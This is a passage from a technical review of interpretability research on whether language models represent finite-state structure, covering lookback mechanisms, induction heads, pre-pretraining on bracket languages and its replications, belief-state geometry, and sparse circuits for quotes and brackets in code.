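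The method also worked on some real data. With more than 1,000 trials in the prompt, a language model predicted the choices of mice in a visual task with 86.2% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for a model that neuroscientists had built around hidden states. On a harder task, in which rats had to learn changing reward probabilities, it did much worse than a specialised model. Dai and colleagues note that extracting the transition probabilities from the language model's internal activity would not be easy, so even where it predicted well, they did not get a description of the process that produced the data.

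These experiments show that pretrained models can learn the statistics of a new source without any change to their weights. They are weaker evidence about how models read prose. The strings in a prompt repeat an unknown rule hundreds of times, but the reader of a story usually knows the rules already, such as that a cup's contents move with the cup, and has to apply each one to events that happen once.

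### Characters and boxes in stories

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave models very short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, then asked what one character believes a container holds. They did not fine-tune the models, and they report their main results for Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla then fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The model marks each character, object and drink as first or second in its category. At the word "coffee", it brings together the marks for Carla, the cup and the drink. To answer the question, the model uses the marks for Carla and the cup to find the mark "second drink", then uses that mark to retrieve the word "coffee". Prakash and colleagues call each of these two retrieval steps a lookback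 and compare it to following a pointer in a computer program.

Their most convincing evidence comes from a second story in which Carla acts first and fills her cup with tea. The researchers copied the activity at the final position from this story into the run on the original one. When the copied activity came from a layer between 34 and 52, the model output "beer". That is the wrong answer for both stories, but it is what a pointer to the first drink would retrieve from the original. Copying after layer 56 produced "tea", because by then the model had already retrieved the word.

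The mechanism doesn't resemble an automaton much. A lookback leaves the facts where they appeared in the text and retrieves one when it is needed to answer a question, rather than updating a state after every symbol. However, each container in these stories is filled only once, so the stories fall on StateBench's lowest level, where a model has nothing to update.

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses stories in which things do change. Seven boxes hold various objects, and sentences such as "Remove the jar from Box 2" add, remove or move them. An automaton tracking ten such objects, each in one of the boxes or in none, would need 8^10 states, or about a billion, although a network could store each object's place separately. The researchers tested pretrained models without fine-tuning, so this is the most direct evidence on whether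 such models already have the scan.

Linear probes detected no running record of the boxes. At the last word of the question, probes on CodeLlama-13B could tell whether an object was in the box in question about 90% of the time, where chance was 50%. Probes for the location of every object mentioned in the story were right less than 30% of the time. If the model worked through the changes in order, the box's earlier contents should show up in earlier layers, but they did not. The model seemed to gather the relevant facts in parallel once it reached the question. Llama-3.1-70B gave similar results, though a linear probe can miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form.

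Fine-tuning may explain why this differs from what Li and colleagues found, but Tang and colleagues suspect that the wording matters more. Their sentences name the object that moves, so a model can find most answers by looking up mentions of the box. A list of swaps doesn't name what is under each cup, so a model can't look up the answer that way. If they are right, the two results describe different tasks, and most prose is probably more like the box task.

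CodeLlama handled removals very differently from an automaton. When a sentence removed an object, the model attached a kind of "removed" tag to the object's name, which made it less likely to mention that object in any box. Tang and colleagues predicted that this would cause errors and wrote new stories to check. In one, the hat is in Box 3 and the story says "Remove the hat from Box 0". The hat should stay in Box 3, but CodeLlama left it out in 84% of such cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 49%. Erasing the tag at a single layer restored the hat to the answer in about two thirds of CodeLlama's errors. The original stories could not have revealed the problem, because each object appeared in only one box, so removing it everywhere gave the right answer. On those stories, an automaton that tracked every box correctly would have matched CodeLlama's correct answers even though the model worked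 differently.

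## Are circuits learned on formal languages reused for natural language?

CodeLlama kept no running record of the boxes, so anything it shares with networks trained on automata is probably smaller than a complete state tracker. Some researchers look for shared components by finding a circuit in a network trained on artificial strings and building it into a language model. Others train a model on artificial strings, then on text, and check what remains from the first stage.

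### Attention heads that count n-grams

*In-Context Language Learning* studies the case closest to regular languages. Its training data came from randomly generated probabilistic automata with 4 to 12 states and 4 to 18 symbols. Each training sequence contained 10 to 20 strings from a single automaton. The test sequences came from automata the model had never seen, so it had to infer each automaton from the prompt.

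They then looked inside an eight-layer transformer with one attention head per layer. The heads in layers 2 and 3 each attended to the previous token, and together they made the two preceding tokens available to later layers. The head in layer 5 attended to the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the two most recent tokens. Suppose the sequence contains nhc, nhf and another nhc, and now ends in nh. An ideal head would divide its attention equally among the two c's and the f, which gives c a probability of 2/3 and f a probability of 1/3. This is a 3-gram model whose counts come from the prompt instead of a training corpus, and the researchers call such a head an n-gram head.

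An n-gram head doesn't track the automaton's state. A model that had inferred the automaton might be expected to attend to earlier symbols produced from the same state, but this head showed no such preference. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), a 12-layer transformer's next-token predictions were 0.21 away from those of a 3-gram model and 0.36 away from the true automaton's. They were closest, at 0.16, to those of a small network that received only n-gram frequencies and had learned how to weigh them. Probes could tell from the transformers' activity whether two positions shared an automaton state, and they worked better on transformers than on other architectures. But in automata this small, the last two symbols probably reveal much of the state.

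Transformers seem to acquire induction heads in stages. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024), small transformers first matched the frequencies of single symbols, then of pairs, then of triples, with a long plateau before each sudden improvement.

The researchers behind the automata experiment next built n-gram heads into language models and trained them on ordinary text. The heads' attention patterns were fixed, and the models learned only how to use what the heads retrieved. Sets of three heads, which matched one, two and three preceding tokens, replaced the second layer and the second-to-last layer. The models had 340 million parameters and trained on 7 billion tokens:

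| Model | Perplexity without n-gram heads | Perplexity with n-gram heads | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 16.96 | 15.82 | 6.7% |
| RetNet | 16.55 | 15.86 | 4.2% |
| GLA | 15.65 | 15.24 | 2.6% |

The RetNet and GLA architectures carry a state forward, as recurrent networks do. In GLA, heads that matched only one preceding token lowered perplexity by 0.7%, so most of the improvement depended on longer matches.

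A mechanism found with random automata is therefore useful for text, but this doesn't show that models trained on text already have it. The transformer's improvement with added n-gram heads suggests that models of this size learn the mechanism badly from text, because a model that already had good n-gram heads would have gained little from more. These heads also work by looking up repeated patterns, which a model can do without following an automaton's states.

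### Pre-pretraining on brackets

In pre-pretraining, nobody chooses the circuit in advance. A model first trains briefly on synthetic sequences, and ordinary training on text then starts from the resulting weights instead of random ones. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, compared four synthetic languages. They expected the best ones to have a hierarchical structure and to be expressible in C-RASP, the counting language that predicts length generalisation. Their first experiments used a model with 160 million parameters and about 665 million tokens of web text:

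| Training before the text | Example | In C-RASP? | Final loss on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-Dyck (one bracket type, nested) | `((()))` | Yes | 3.760 |
| k-Dyck (many types, nested) | `([{}])` | No | 3.743 |
| k-Shuffle Dyck (many types, which may cross) | `([{])}` | Yes | 3.741 |
| Copying (the same sequence twice) | `123123` | No | 3.792 |
| More web text | | | 3.754 |
| None | | | 3.780 |

The loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better. Random strings gave a higher loss than no pre-pretraining at all, so extra training steps alone don't explain the benefit. Hu and colleagues also generated strings with the same n-gram statistics as k-Shuffle Dyck but without its bracket rule, and these helped less than the real brackets. k-Shuffle Dyck gave a lower loss than k-Dyck, but the difference is much smaller than the variation between runs. The better argument for k-Shuffle Dyck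 is that it reached its best result in half as many training steps.

None of the four languages is regular, though the three bracket languages become regular if nesting depth is capped. The published code for k-Shuffle Dyck allows at most 16 open brackets. Because brackets of different types may cross, an automaton for these strings needs to store only how many of each type are open. With the 64 types in the main experiments, that takes about 2.7 × 10^16 states. The training strings therefore come from a regular language, but its automaton is much larger than the ones researchers usually study.

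Hu and colleagues then trained a 1-billion-parameter model. After training on about 30 million tokens of k-Shuffle Dyck, it matched the baseline's final loss at 1.10 billion tokens in total, while the baseline took 1.63 billion. The often-quoted 33% saving comes from this comparison.

To test whether the smaller model still used what it had learned from brackets, they pruned its attention heads. Right after the bracket phase, they searched for the half of the heads that mattered most for predicting brackets. They then trained the complete model on text before disabling the other half, replacing each disabled head's output with its average. The remaining heads predicted text better than random sets of the same size and better than the disabled half would have, but worse than the complete model.

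They repeated the test on BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which the model should give the grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. Pruning reduced accuracy more on pairs that test word forms than on pairs that test sentence structure, which fits the idea that the bracket heads mostly handle structure.

The pruning test shows that heads important for brackets were also important for text, but not that they still did the same job. Training on brackets may have left some heads with stronger or more orderly outputs, which made them easier to train for a new job on text. Comparing them with random sets of heads doesn't rule this out. A stricter test would identify what the heads do with brackets and check whether they do the same thing with text.

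### The replications

Mita, Someya and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at 1 billion parameters in *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models*. They used three seeds, which fix the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights. On average, k-Shuffle Dyck saved 29% of the tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. Their own language, MP-STRUCT Core, which places markers beside the brackets to show which ones belong together, saved 31% even though C-RASP can't express it. This difference is too small to rank the two languages, but the MP-STRUCT Core result and the earlier k-Dyck result together give good reason to doubt that C-RASP identifies the most useful languages.

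Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, tested the method on six European languages, with two tokenizers, three model sizes and three seeds. Each model trained on about 655 million tokens of text. The smallest models covered 48 combinations of natural language, bracket language and tokenizer. The method helped all three seeds in 20 combinations, hurt all three in 6, and helped some seeds but hurt others in the remaining 22. In English, it helped all three seeds in seven of eight combinations, so Hu and colleagues' original result mostly holds for the language in which they found it.

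Gemma's tokenizer splits the numbers that stand for brackets into digits, so bracket 81 becomes an 8 followed by a 1, and the model in effect learns a different formal language. Gains were smaller on average with that tokenizer. If models reused a circuit for crossing brackets to handle crossing dependencies between words, k-Shuffle Dyck should help most with natural languages that have many such dependencies. Riazhskykh and colleagues expected this pattern but did not find it.

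Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) later ran much larger experiments in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*. They trained models with 500 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on four mixtures of text, usually for 21 billion tokens. They also trained 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and a 7-billion-parameter model on 75.5 billion. They judged the models mainly by average score on ten benchmarks, which included reading comprehension and science questions.

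Pre-pretraining on k-Shuffle Dyck raised the average score by at least 0.6 points in 9 of the 12 combinations of model size and mixture. The same number of extra steps on text made little difference. In one of the long runs, the 3-billion-parameter model scored higher after 63 billion tokens than the baseline after 84 billion. The gain was smaller at 7 billion parameters, about 0.6 points on average, but it was positive in every measurement.

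Yamaguchi and colleagues found little evidence for Hu and colleagues' suggestion that training on brackets prepares a model to learn grammar. BLiMP scores improved by more than their ordinary fluctuation during training in only 1 of the 12 combinations. Scores on a test of repeating a list of nouns from earlier in a passage improved in all 12, and by more than the fluctuation in 7. They concluded that pre-pretraining improves long-range retrieval, the ability to find information far back in the text.

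Yamaguchi and colleagues also compared k-Shuffle Dyck with other synthetic tasks. One used neural cellular automata, grids of cells in which a small network updates each cell from its neighbours. These sequences have no grammar, yet they raised the average by 1.2 points at 3 billion parameters, about as much as k-Shuffle Dyck's 1.3. A task of removing duplicates from a list lowered it by 7.2 points. Yamaguchi and colleagues point out that predicting a grid's next state requires the model to look up particular earlier positions, whereas removing duplicates requires only a record of which tokens have appeared.

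The retrieval explanation is less convincing for k-Shuffle Dyck itself. Because bracket types can cross, a model only needs to count the open brackets of each type, not find the opening bracket that matches a closing one. That is why C-RASP can express the language. Also, in the longest runs, on 100 billion tokens of web text, the benchmark average was 1.6 points above the baseline, but the score for repeating nouns, a measure of retrieval, was slightly worse.

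*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) had already reported lasting gains from the cellular-automaton task. In models with 1.6 billion and 3 billion parameters, pre-pretraining on 164 million tokens of the task lowered final perplexity by 4% to 6%, in one case after 98 billion tokens of text. Pre-pretraining on ten times as much text was less effective. Resetting the attention layers to random weights before the text phase did more harm than resetting any other part tested. Much of the benefit therefore lies in the attention layers, though the test did not identify a particular circuit.

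### A better baseline

Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, reproduced one of the cellular-automaton results, then eliminated the gain by changing how the token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input, were initialized. In a model with 400 million parameters, pre-pretraining lowered perplexity by 5.4% when the embeddings started as random numbers with a standard deviation of 1. Reducing that standard deviation to 0.02 improved the baseline by 9.0%, and the results with and without pre-pretraining were then indistinguishable.

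They also compared methods at equal total compute, so each synthetic token replaced a token of text. Their largest model had 881 million parameters and trained on 50 billion tokens. No synthetic task gave a lower loss on text than training on text alone, even when only 100 million tokens of text were available and had to be repeated. Pre-pretraining did help when it was added to a fixed, small amount of text. With each method tuned separately, pre-pretraining on brackets or cellular automata lowered the loss at 50 million and 100 million tokens of text, but with the best initialisation the advantage disappeared by 1 billion.

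Stern and colleagues then tracked how well models still predicted the synthetic sequences, and found that this ability began to decline as soon as text training started. Mixing synthetic sequences in throughout training preserved the ability but did not significantly improve results on text. The researchers suspect that text training also gradually overwrites the useful structure. They may be right, but a model could also lose the ability to turn its heads' outputs into bracket predictions while keeping the heads. Examining the heads directly would show whether they survive.

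### Moving an induction circuit from one model to another

In *What Survives the Reset* (November 2026), Fittschen, Messner and colleagues pre-pretrained models with 127 million parameters on English, German, Turkish, part-of-speech tags or the formal language k-Shuffle Dyck. Before training the models further on English text, they replaced the tokenizer, the embeddings and the output layer, so any benefit from pre-pretraining had to come from the layers in between.

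After training on 10 million words of English text, the model that started from the best English donor had 45% lower perplexity than one that started from random weights. The reduction was 37% with a Turkish donor, 35% with German, 20% with part-of-speech tags and 11% with k-Shuffle Dyck. Turkish helped almost as much as English, so most of the benefit can't have come from knowledge of English. Fittschen and colleagues traced the benefit to the induction circuit.

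The circuit's two attention steps happen in different heads. In these models, they also depend on the first layer, which writes the same constant vector at every position. On the sequence a b c a b, a previous-token head uses this constant to attend one position back and label c as "preceded by b". At the final b, an induction head in a later layer then finds that label and predicts c. The n-gram head from the automata experiment does the same thing but matches two tokens instead of one.

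The timing fits this explanation. In longer runs, the English donor's advantage peaked at about 30% while only the pre-pretrained model had induction heads. The advantage mostly disappeared between 15 and 30 million words, as the baseline formed its own. The heads also stayed in place. Three runs that continued training the same English donor with different seeds ended with induction heads in almost the same places, while three runs from one set of random weights had no overlap.

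Fittschen and colleagues then moved the circuit. In grafting, they copied parts of the English donor into a model whose other weights were random. In re-drawing, they gave those parts of the donor new random weights and left the rest alone. The circuit consisted of the whole first layer, two previous-token heads and four induction heads. After 30 million words of text, the resulting models had these shares of the full donor's gain:

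| Part of the donor | Grafted into a random model | Re-drawn in the donor |
|---|---|---|
| First layer alone | 14% | 30% |
| Six circuit heads without the first layer | 15% | 59% |
| First layer and six random heads | 37% | 28% |
| First layer and six circuit heads | 79% | 6% |

The random heads came from the same layers as the circuit heads, so copying more trained weights does not fully explain the extra gain. The table also shows that the six circuit heads are of little use without the first layer, because the previous-token heads need that layer's constant vector.

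Copied weights could still contain some knowledge of language. To rule this out, the researchers wrote the circuit into a random model by hand, using measurements from the donor but none of its weights. For instance, they set the previous-token heads so that their attention peaked exactly one position back. After 30 million words of text, this model had a perplexity of 70.5, compared with 70.9 for the full donor and 88.4 for the random baseline. The hand-built circuit therefore provided 102% of the donor's gain over the baseline.

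This is much stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than the pruning test. However, the circuit came from a donor trained on English. The k-Shuffle Dyck donor formed no induction heads and passed on only one previous-token head. Models that started from it formed induction heads no earlier than the baseline, but they still kept an advantage of around 5% up to 100 million words of text. By 300 million words, the best of them had the lowest perplexity, at 32.2, compared with 32.9 for the English donor and 33.2 for the baseline.

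That lead depends on one k-Shuffle Dyck donor, which had trained on 100 million words' worth of brackets. The donors with less bracket training ended between 33.0 and 33.5, about level with the baseline. The winning model had also received a third more total training than the baseline, which might have caught up if it had received the same amount, all on text. Fittschen and colleagues did not investigate which circuit, if any, produced the bracket donor's advantage.

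### Why the results disagree

The studies differ in size, training length and what they count as a gain:

| Study | Parameters | Tokens of text | Measure | Effect of pre-pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 160M and 1B | 0.7B and 1.6B | Loss | 33% fewer tokens at 1B parameters |
| Mita and colleagues | 1B | Under 2B | Loss | About 30% fewer tokens |
| Riazhskykh and colleagues | 253M to 884M | 0.7B | Loss | Varies with tokenizer, language and seed |
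| Lee and colleagues | 400M to 3B | Up to 98B | Perplexity | 4% to 6% lower in the larger models |
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | 500M to 7B | 21B to 100B | Benchmarks | Usually about 1 point higher |
| Stern and colleagues | Up to 881M | Up to 50B | Loss at equal compute | No gain |
| Fittschen and colleagues | 127M | Up to about 0.4B | Perplexity | Large at first, then small |

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring gains in saved tokens. Stern and colleagues calculate that the 33% saving corresponds to a final perplexity only about 2% lower. Late in training, a model needs many more tokens for each small improvement, so a slight difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in tokens. A change of seed or tokenizer that shifts the loss by about a percent can therefore appear as a large saving or a large waste of tokens. This makes the reversals that Riazhskykh and colleagues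 found less surprising.

Equal compute explains less than it might seem to, because Hu and colleagues included the bracket tokens in their total of 1.10 billion and still found a saving. The quality of the baseline is a more likely explanation. Stern and colleagues improved their baseline more by changing its initial embeddings than Lee and colleagues had improved the larger models with cellular automata, and they also used a different optimiser and tuned the models more extensively. Lee and colleagues had found that cellular automata still did better than a random initialisation that copied some simple statistics of trained weights, but that initialisation is a different change from the one that removed the gain.

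The amount of text matters too. If pre-pretraining supplies an induction circuit, it can help only until the baseline learns one, which took 15 to 30 million words in the small models. This roughly fits Stern and colleagues' finding that gains at 50 and 100 million tokens disappear by 1 billion. A good initialisation might work partly by helping the baseline form such circuits sooner, but none of these studies measured that.

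Forming an induction circuit earlier can't easily explain why Yamaguchi and colleagues still found gains after 100 billion tokens, since the baseline model should have formed its own long before then. Some effects of pre-pretraining do seem to last that long. *Logic Before Language* (2026) used logical derivations as the synthetic data and reports that this made layers differ from one another in ways that persisted through 100 billion tokens of text, though these differences may not be useful to the model.

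Yamaguchi and colleagues measured benchmark scores and did not claim a better loss on text, so their results don't directly contradict those of Stern and colleagues. But Stern and colleagues also tested their 881-million-parameter model on a large set of benchmarks and found no improvement. The larger gains may appear only in larger models. They may also depend on the initialisation, which Yamaguchi and colleagues did not vary. Most of their configurations had a single run, and their stability check compared different stages of that run, not different seeds. Repeating the 3-billion-parameter experiment with several seeds and a better initialisation would help most to resolve the disagreement.

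### Which sequences produce induction heads?

Transformers trained on random automata formed n-gram heads, and those trained on English text and part-of-speech tags formed induction heads. Lee and colleagues found that models trained on cellular automata had 22 times as many heads that match repeated tokens as untrained models. Fittschen and colleagues found no such heads in models trained on k-Shuffle Dyck.

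A likely reason is that looking up what happened earlier in a sequence helps prediction only in some kinds of data. Each random automaton has its own transitions, and each cellular automaton has its own update rule, so a model has to infer them from the earlier part of the sequence. Each English article likewise repeats its own names and phrases. In k-Shuffle Dyck, the rule is the same in every string and the generator picks each new bracket type at random, so checking which bracket followed last time doesn't help. Whether a model learns this circuit from a formal language would then depend on whether the language's rules change between sequences, not on whether the language is regular.

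This supports the weak version of the shared-mechanism claim, that networks trained on different data arrive at the same algorithm, in this case one that finds and copies repeated patterns. Models trained only on text also form induction heads, so pre-pretraining on a formal language can only help them form sooner. None of these experiments has shown a model reusing on text a circuit that tracks an automaton's state.

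The most relevant test for regular languages would be to pre-pretrain a model on small automata, such as the parity machine or the three cups, until it tracked their states reliably. Researchers could then train it on text and graft or re-draw the state-tracking circuit, as Fittschen and colleagues did with induction. If re-drawing the circuit did not change the model's performance on text, then the model had not learned to use the circuit for text.

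## Do models trained on text contain finite-state structure?

Ordinary text, unlike the parity machine's input, seldom lets a reader be certain of the current state. Someone who has read only "The bank" can't tell whether the text is about money or a river, and can at best give each a probability. So if a model trained on text has anything like an automaton's states, they are probably belief states, which consist of such probabilities.

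### Updating a belief state

Suppose a source has two hidden states, A and B. In A it emits x with probability 0.9 and y with probability 0.1, and in B these probabilities are reversed. After each symbol, it stays in the same state with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. An observer who knows these probabilities, but not which state the source started in, initially gives each state a probability of 0.5.

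If the first symbol is x, the observer multiplies each probability by the chance of an x in that state, which gives 0.45 for A and 0.05 for B. Dividing both by their sum, 0.5, turns them into 0.9 and 0.1. The source may then have switched, so the probability that it is now in A is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The same steps for longer strings give:

| Symbols read | Probability of A | Probability of B |
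|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| x | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| xx | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| xy | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| xyx | 0.77 | 0.23 |

The same formula updates the belief state for every source of this kind. For each symbol x, let T_x be the table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the source, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j. If b is the current belief state and the next symbol is x, the new belief state is b T_x divided by the sum of the entries of b T_x.

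The source has only two states, but the observer's probabilities for them keep taking new values as the string grows. Predicting a finite-state source as well as possible can therefore require tracking a continuous quantity. These probabilities, called the belief state, are a point on a line segment if there are two hidden states and a point in a triangle if there are three. Each corner of the triangle represents certainty about one state.

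### Belief states in small transformers

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on strings from hidden Markov models. One source, Mess3, has three states and three symbols, and its possible belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. The researchers fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the transformer's residual stream to the correct belief state, and the mapped activity reproduced the fractal. The fractal also appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs before fitting, every point collapsed to the centre, so the fitting procedure can't produce the fractal by itself.

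For Mess3, however, different belief states also give different predictions for the next symbol, and any well-trained model has to compute those predictions. The researchers therefore used another source that emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if exactly one of the first two was 1. Whatever the first bit is, the second is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but an observer has to remember the first bit to predict the third. This source has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol.

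The transformer distinguished belief states even when they gave the same next-symbol prediction. Distances between the true belief states accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between the transformer's representations of them, while distances between next-symbol predictions accounted for only 31%. The comparison somewhat favours belief states, because the researchers had fitted the linear map to them. But if the transformer's activity had contained only next-symbol predictions, no map could have separated belief states with the same prediction. The full pattern appeared only when the researchers combined the activity of all the layers.

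Shai and colleagues showed that the transformers contain the belief states, but they did not intervene on the activity, so they did not show how the transformers update or use those states. They also mention a hand-built transformer that solves the three-bit task without representing belief states linearly, so accurate prediction doesn't require a linear representation. Their sources had at most five states, whereas a belief state for natural language would contain more numbers than a residual stream can hold, so a text-trained model would have to compress it.

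### Several sources at once

One way to compress a belief state over several independent sources is to split it into a separate one for each source. Five sources with three states each have 3^5 = 243 joint states, so a joint belief state needs 242 numbers (the probabilities sum to 1, so the last follows from the rest). Five separate belief states need two numbers each, or ten in all.

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether a transformer represents independent sources jointly or separately. They ran five such sources side by side and merged their outputs into one of 432 tokens at each step, so nothing in a token showed that it had five parts. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the residual stream, while a joint belief state would have needed 135. Each source had its own subspace, and the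 subspaces were nearly orthogonal.

The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are real, and this uncertainty makes its beliefs about the five sources depend on each other, so tracking each source separately loses information. The transformers still used about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, and those trained with heavier noise used more only later.

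A model of ordinary text might likewise represent tense, narrator and topic in separate subspaces. That is an extrapolation, since the parts of a real text depend on one another in far more complicated ways. In these experiments, each source's belief states also matched its next-symbol predictions one to one, so the results can't show whether the transformers encoded any information beyond those predictions.

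### A ring planted in generated text

In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) tried to combine a known hidden state with text closer to real language. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's activity as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. Researchers call these directions features, and many match a recognisable property of the text. Steering adds a feature's direction to the residual stream, which changes what the model writes.

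Jerpelea used Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, to generate 400,000 documents of 256 tokens each, steering it at every token along one of eight unrelated features. The current state of a hidden Markov chain with eight states in a ring determined the feature. At each token, the chain stayed in its state with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of the two neighbouring states, so it spent about 20 tokens in a state on average. The documents look like slightly odd web text. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters, the student, on these documents alone.

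Jerpelea knew the ring and could run Gemma under each of the eight kinds of steering, and could therefore calculate the belief state of an ideal observer. To make the calculation exact, Jerpelea removed the effects of earlier steering from Gemma's memory before each new token, so that only the text and the current state influenced that token. Even this observer identified the correct state at only 76.2% of tokens, because a single token carries about a tenth of a bit of evidence about the state.

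A linear map from the student's best layer to the ideal belief state had an R² of 0.49, which means that it accounted for 49% of the variation. The state it rated most probable was correct at 57.7% of tokens, where guessing would give 12.5%. Jerpelea also trained two control models and tested them on the same documents:

| Training text | R² for the belief state | Correct state | Rank of the true ring order among 2,520 |
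|---|---|---|---|
| Steered, moves only to neighbours on the ring | 0.49 | 57.7% | 1st |
| Steered, jumps to any of the other seven states | 0.41 | 52% | Near the middle |
| Not steered | Low | Above chance | Near the middle |

The control trained on unsteered text shows that training on Gemma's writing is not enough by itself to produce the belief state. The control with free jumps was trained on text with the same eight features, for stays of the same average length, but without the ring. This control's R² of 0.41 shows that most of the student's score comes from recognising which feature is active rather than from having learned how the states follow one another.

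The remaining gap of 0.08 may come from the ring. Jerpelea checked this by comparing the two models on the part of each document before the first switch, where knowing the ring can't help, and they scored the same. There was only one model per condition, so chance could still account for some of the gap.

The last column concerns how the student arranges the eight states. Jerpelea averaged the student's activity over all the tokens in each state, and the eight averages formed a ring in the right order. But this could happen even if the student hadn't learned a ring. Just after a switch, its activity may still contain traces of the previous state, which is always a neighbour, and these traces would pull neighbouring averages together.

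Jerpelea therefore repeated the analysis using only tokens before the first switch. The ring disappeared from the two main directions of variation, but the points still fitted a circle in another plane. That fit accounted for 38% of the variation, more than the fit for any of the other 2,519 ways to order eight states around a ring. The average over all the orders has to be 2/7, or about 29%, so the ring is a real but modest part of the arrangement. The order can't come from the features, because the control with free jumps used the same features and showed no preference for this order.

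Jerpelea did no causal interventions, so we don't know whether the student uses the ring when it predicts. More importantly, Jerpelea deliberately put the ring in the text. The experiment therefore shows that a transformer can learn a finite-state variable hidden among everything else in a text, but not that text written by people contains such variables.

### A search for belief states in Gemma

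In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B, a larger model in the same family, for belief states that nobody had deliberately put there. Levinson grouped the model's features and kept groups whose combined activity seemed to fill a triangle or a tetrahedron, as a belief state over three or four hidden states would. Thirteen groups qualified, as did three of the groups that Levinson assembled from random features.

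Features can form a triangle just because each is active in a different situation, so Levinson tested whether the position inside the triangle predicted the next token better than the best single feature did. It did for five of the 13 real groups and none of the three random ones. This difference is weak evidence, because if real and random groups were equally likely to pass, all five passes would still fall among the real groups about 29% of the time. The earlier screening provides some further evidence of structure, since 13 real groups survived it but only three random ones did.

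Steering the model towards particular corners didn't separate the real groups from the random ones well either, with scores of 0.12 to 0.42 for the real groups and 0.15 to 0.36 for the random ones. The highest-scoring group had corners that seemed to stand for third-person, first-person and second-person text, but a language model used as a judge could hardly recognise the second-person corner. Levinson calls the findings preliminary. To show that these are belief states, someone would also have to check that the position moves from token to token as the update rule requires, which is difficult when nobody knows the hidden states or their transition probabilities.

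### Features that follow one another

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found structure that looks more like an ordinary automaton. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a one-layer transformer that had learned from 100 billion tokens of text and code. Some features activated one another in a fixed order. In a name such as `ARRAY_MAX_VALUE`, one feature is active on the capital letters and another on the underscores, and each makes the tokens that activate the other more likely. In a similar pair for Tamil characters, which the tokenizer often splits in two, one feature predicts the token for the first half of a character and the other predicts the token for the second half. The researchers also drew a four-feature system for simple HTML.

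These features come close to discrete states, although their strength varies. Each feature raises the probability of certain tokens, and the next feature becomes active only when one of those tokens appears in the text. No connection inside the model leads directly from one feature to the next, and Bricken and colleagues point out that the model did not learn the features for the purpose of working together. The state is in the text, and the latest token and the kind of document are usually enough to recover it. A system like this couldn't compute parity, because the latest bit isn't enough to determine whether the number of 1s so far is odd.

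When the researchers switched off a single feature, the tokens it normally predicts became less likely. When they fixed a feature at a high value, the model wrote the corresponding kind of text. These experiments confirm what individual features do, but they don't confirm the diagrams that connect them.

It is hard to say how much of the model these automata cover. One set of 4,096 features recovered 79% of the layer's contribution to prediction, but the automata involve only a handful of features from a smaller set of 512. In larger sets, each of those features splits into several more specific ones, so the number of states depends partly on how many features the researchers extract.

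### Quotes and brackets in code

A circuit inside a model would be better evidence than a pattern in its output, but circuits in ordinary transformers are hard to untangle. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, made this easier by training transformers on Python code with most of their weights forced to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 small tasks, they then looked for the smallest set of components that could still do the task when every other component was fixed at its average activity.

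One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An automaton would do this with three states: outside a string, inside single quotes and inside double quotes. The sparse model uses a circuit with 12 nodes and 9 connections. At the opening mark, it stores one number that identifies the token as a quotation mark and another that is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. To close the string, an attention head uses the first number to find the opening mark and copies the second.

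The stored fact is discrete, as in the automaton, but the model leaves it at the opening mark and retrieves it later instead of carrying it forward, much as Llama retrieved drinks in the stories about Bob and Carla. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines the weights leading into this circuit's neurons and links some of them to narrower cases, such as a quotation mark after a colon in a dictionary.

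Interventions support this account. The circuit alone did the task almost perfectly, and disabling only the circuit severely damaged the model's performance. Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model together with an ordinary dense one, with "bridges" that translate the activity of each into the other. When they changed the quote type in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to end a double-quoted string with a single quote mark. This suggests that the dense model has a similar quantity representing the quote type, though the researchers call the result preliminary.

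Another task is to choose between `]` and `]]` at the end of a Python list, depending on whether it is nested. The model marks every opening bracket, and an attention head averages these marks over all the tokens so far. A later head predicts `]]` only if the average is above a threshold. The model therefore uses a continuous quantity, the share of tokens that are opening brackets, as a substitute for depth. An automaton would instead move up or down one level at each bracket.

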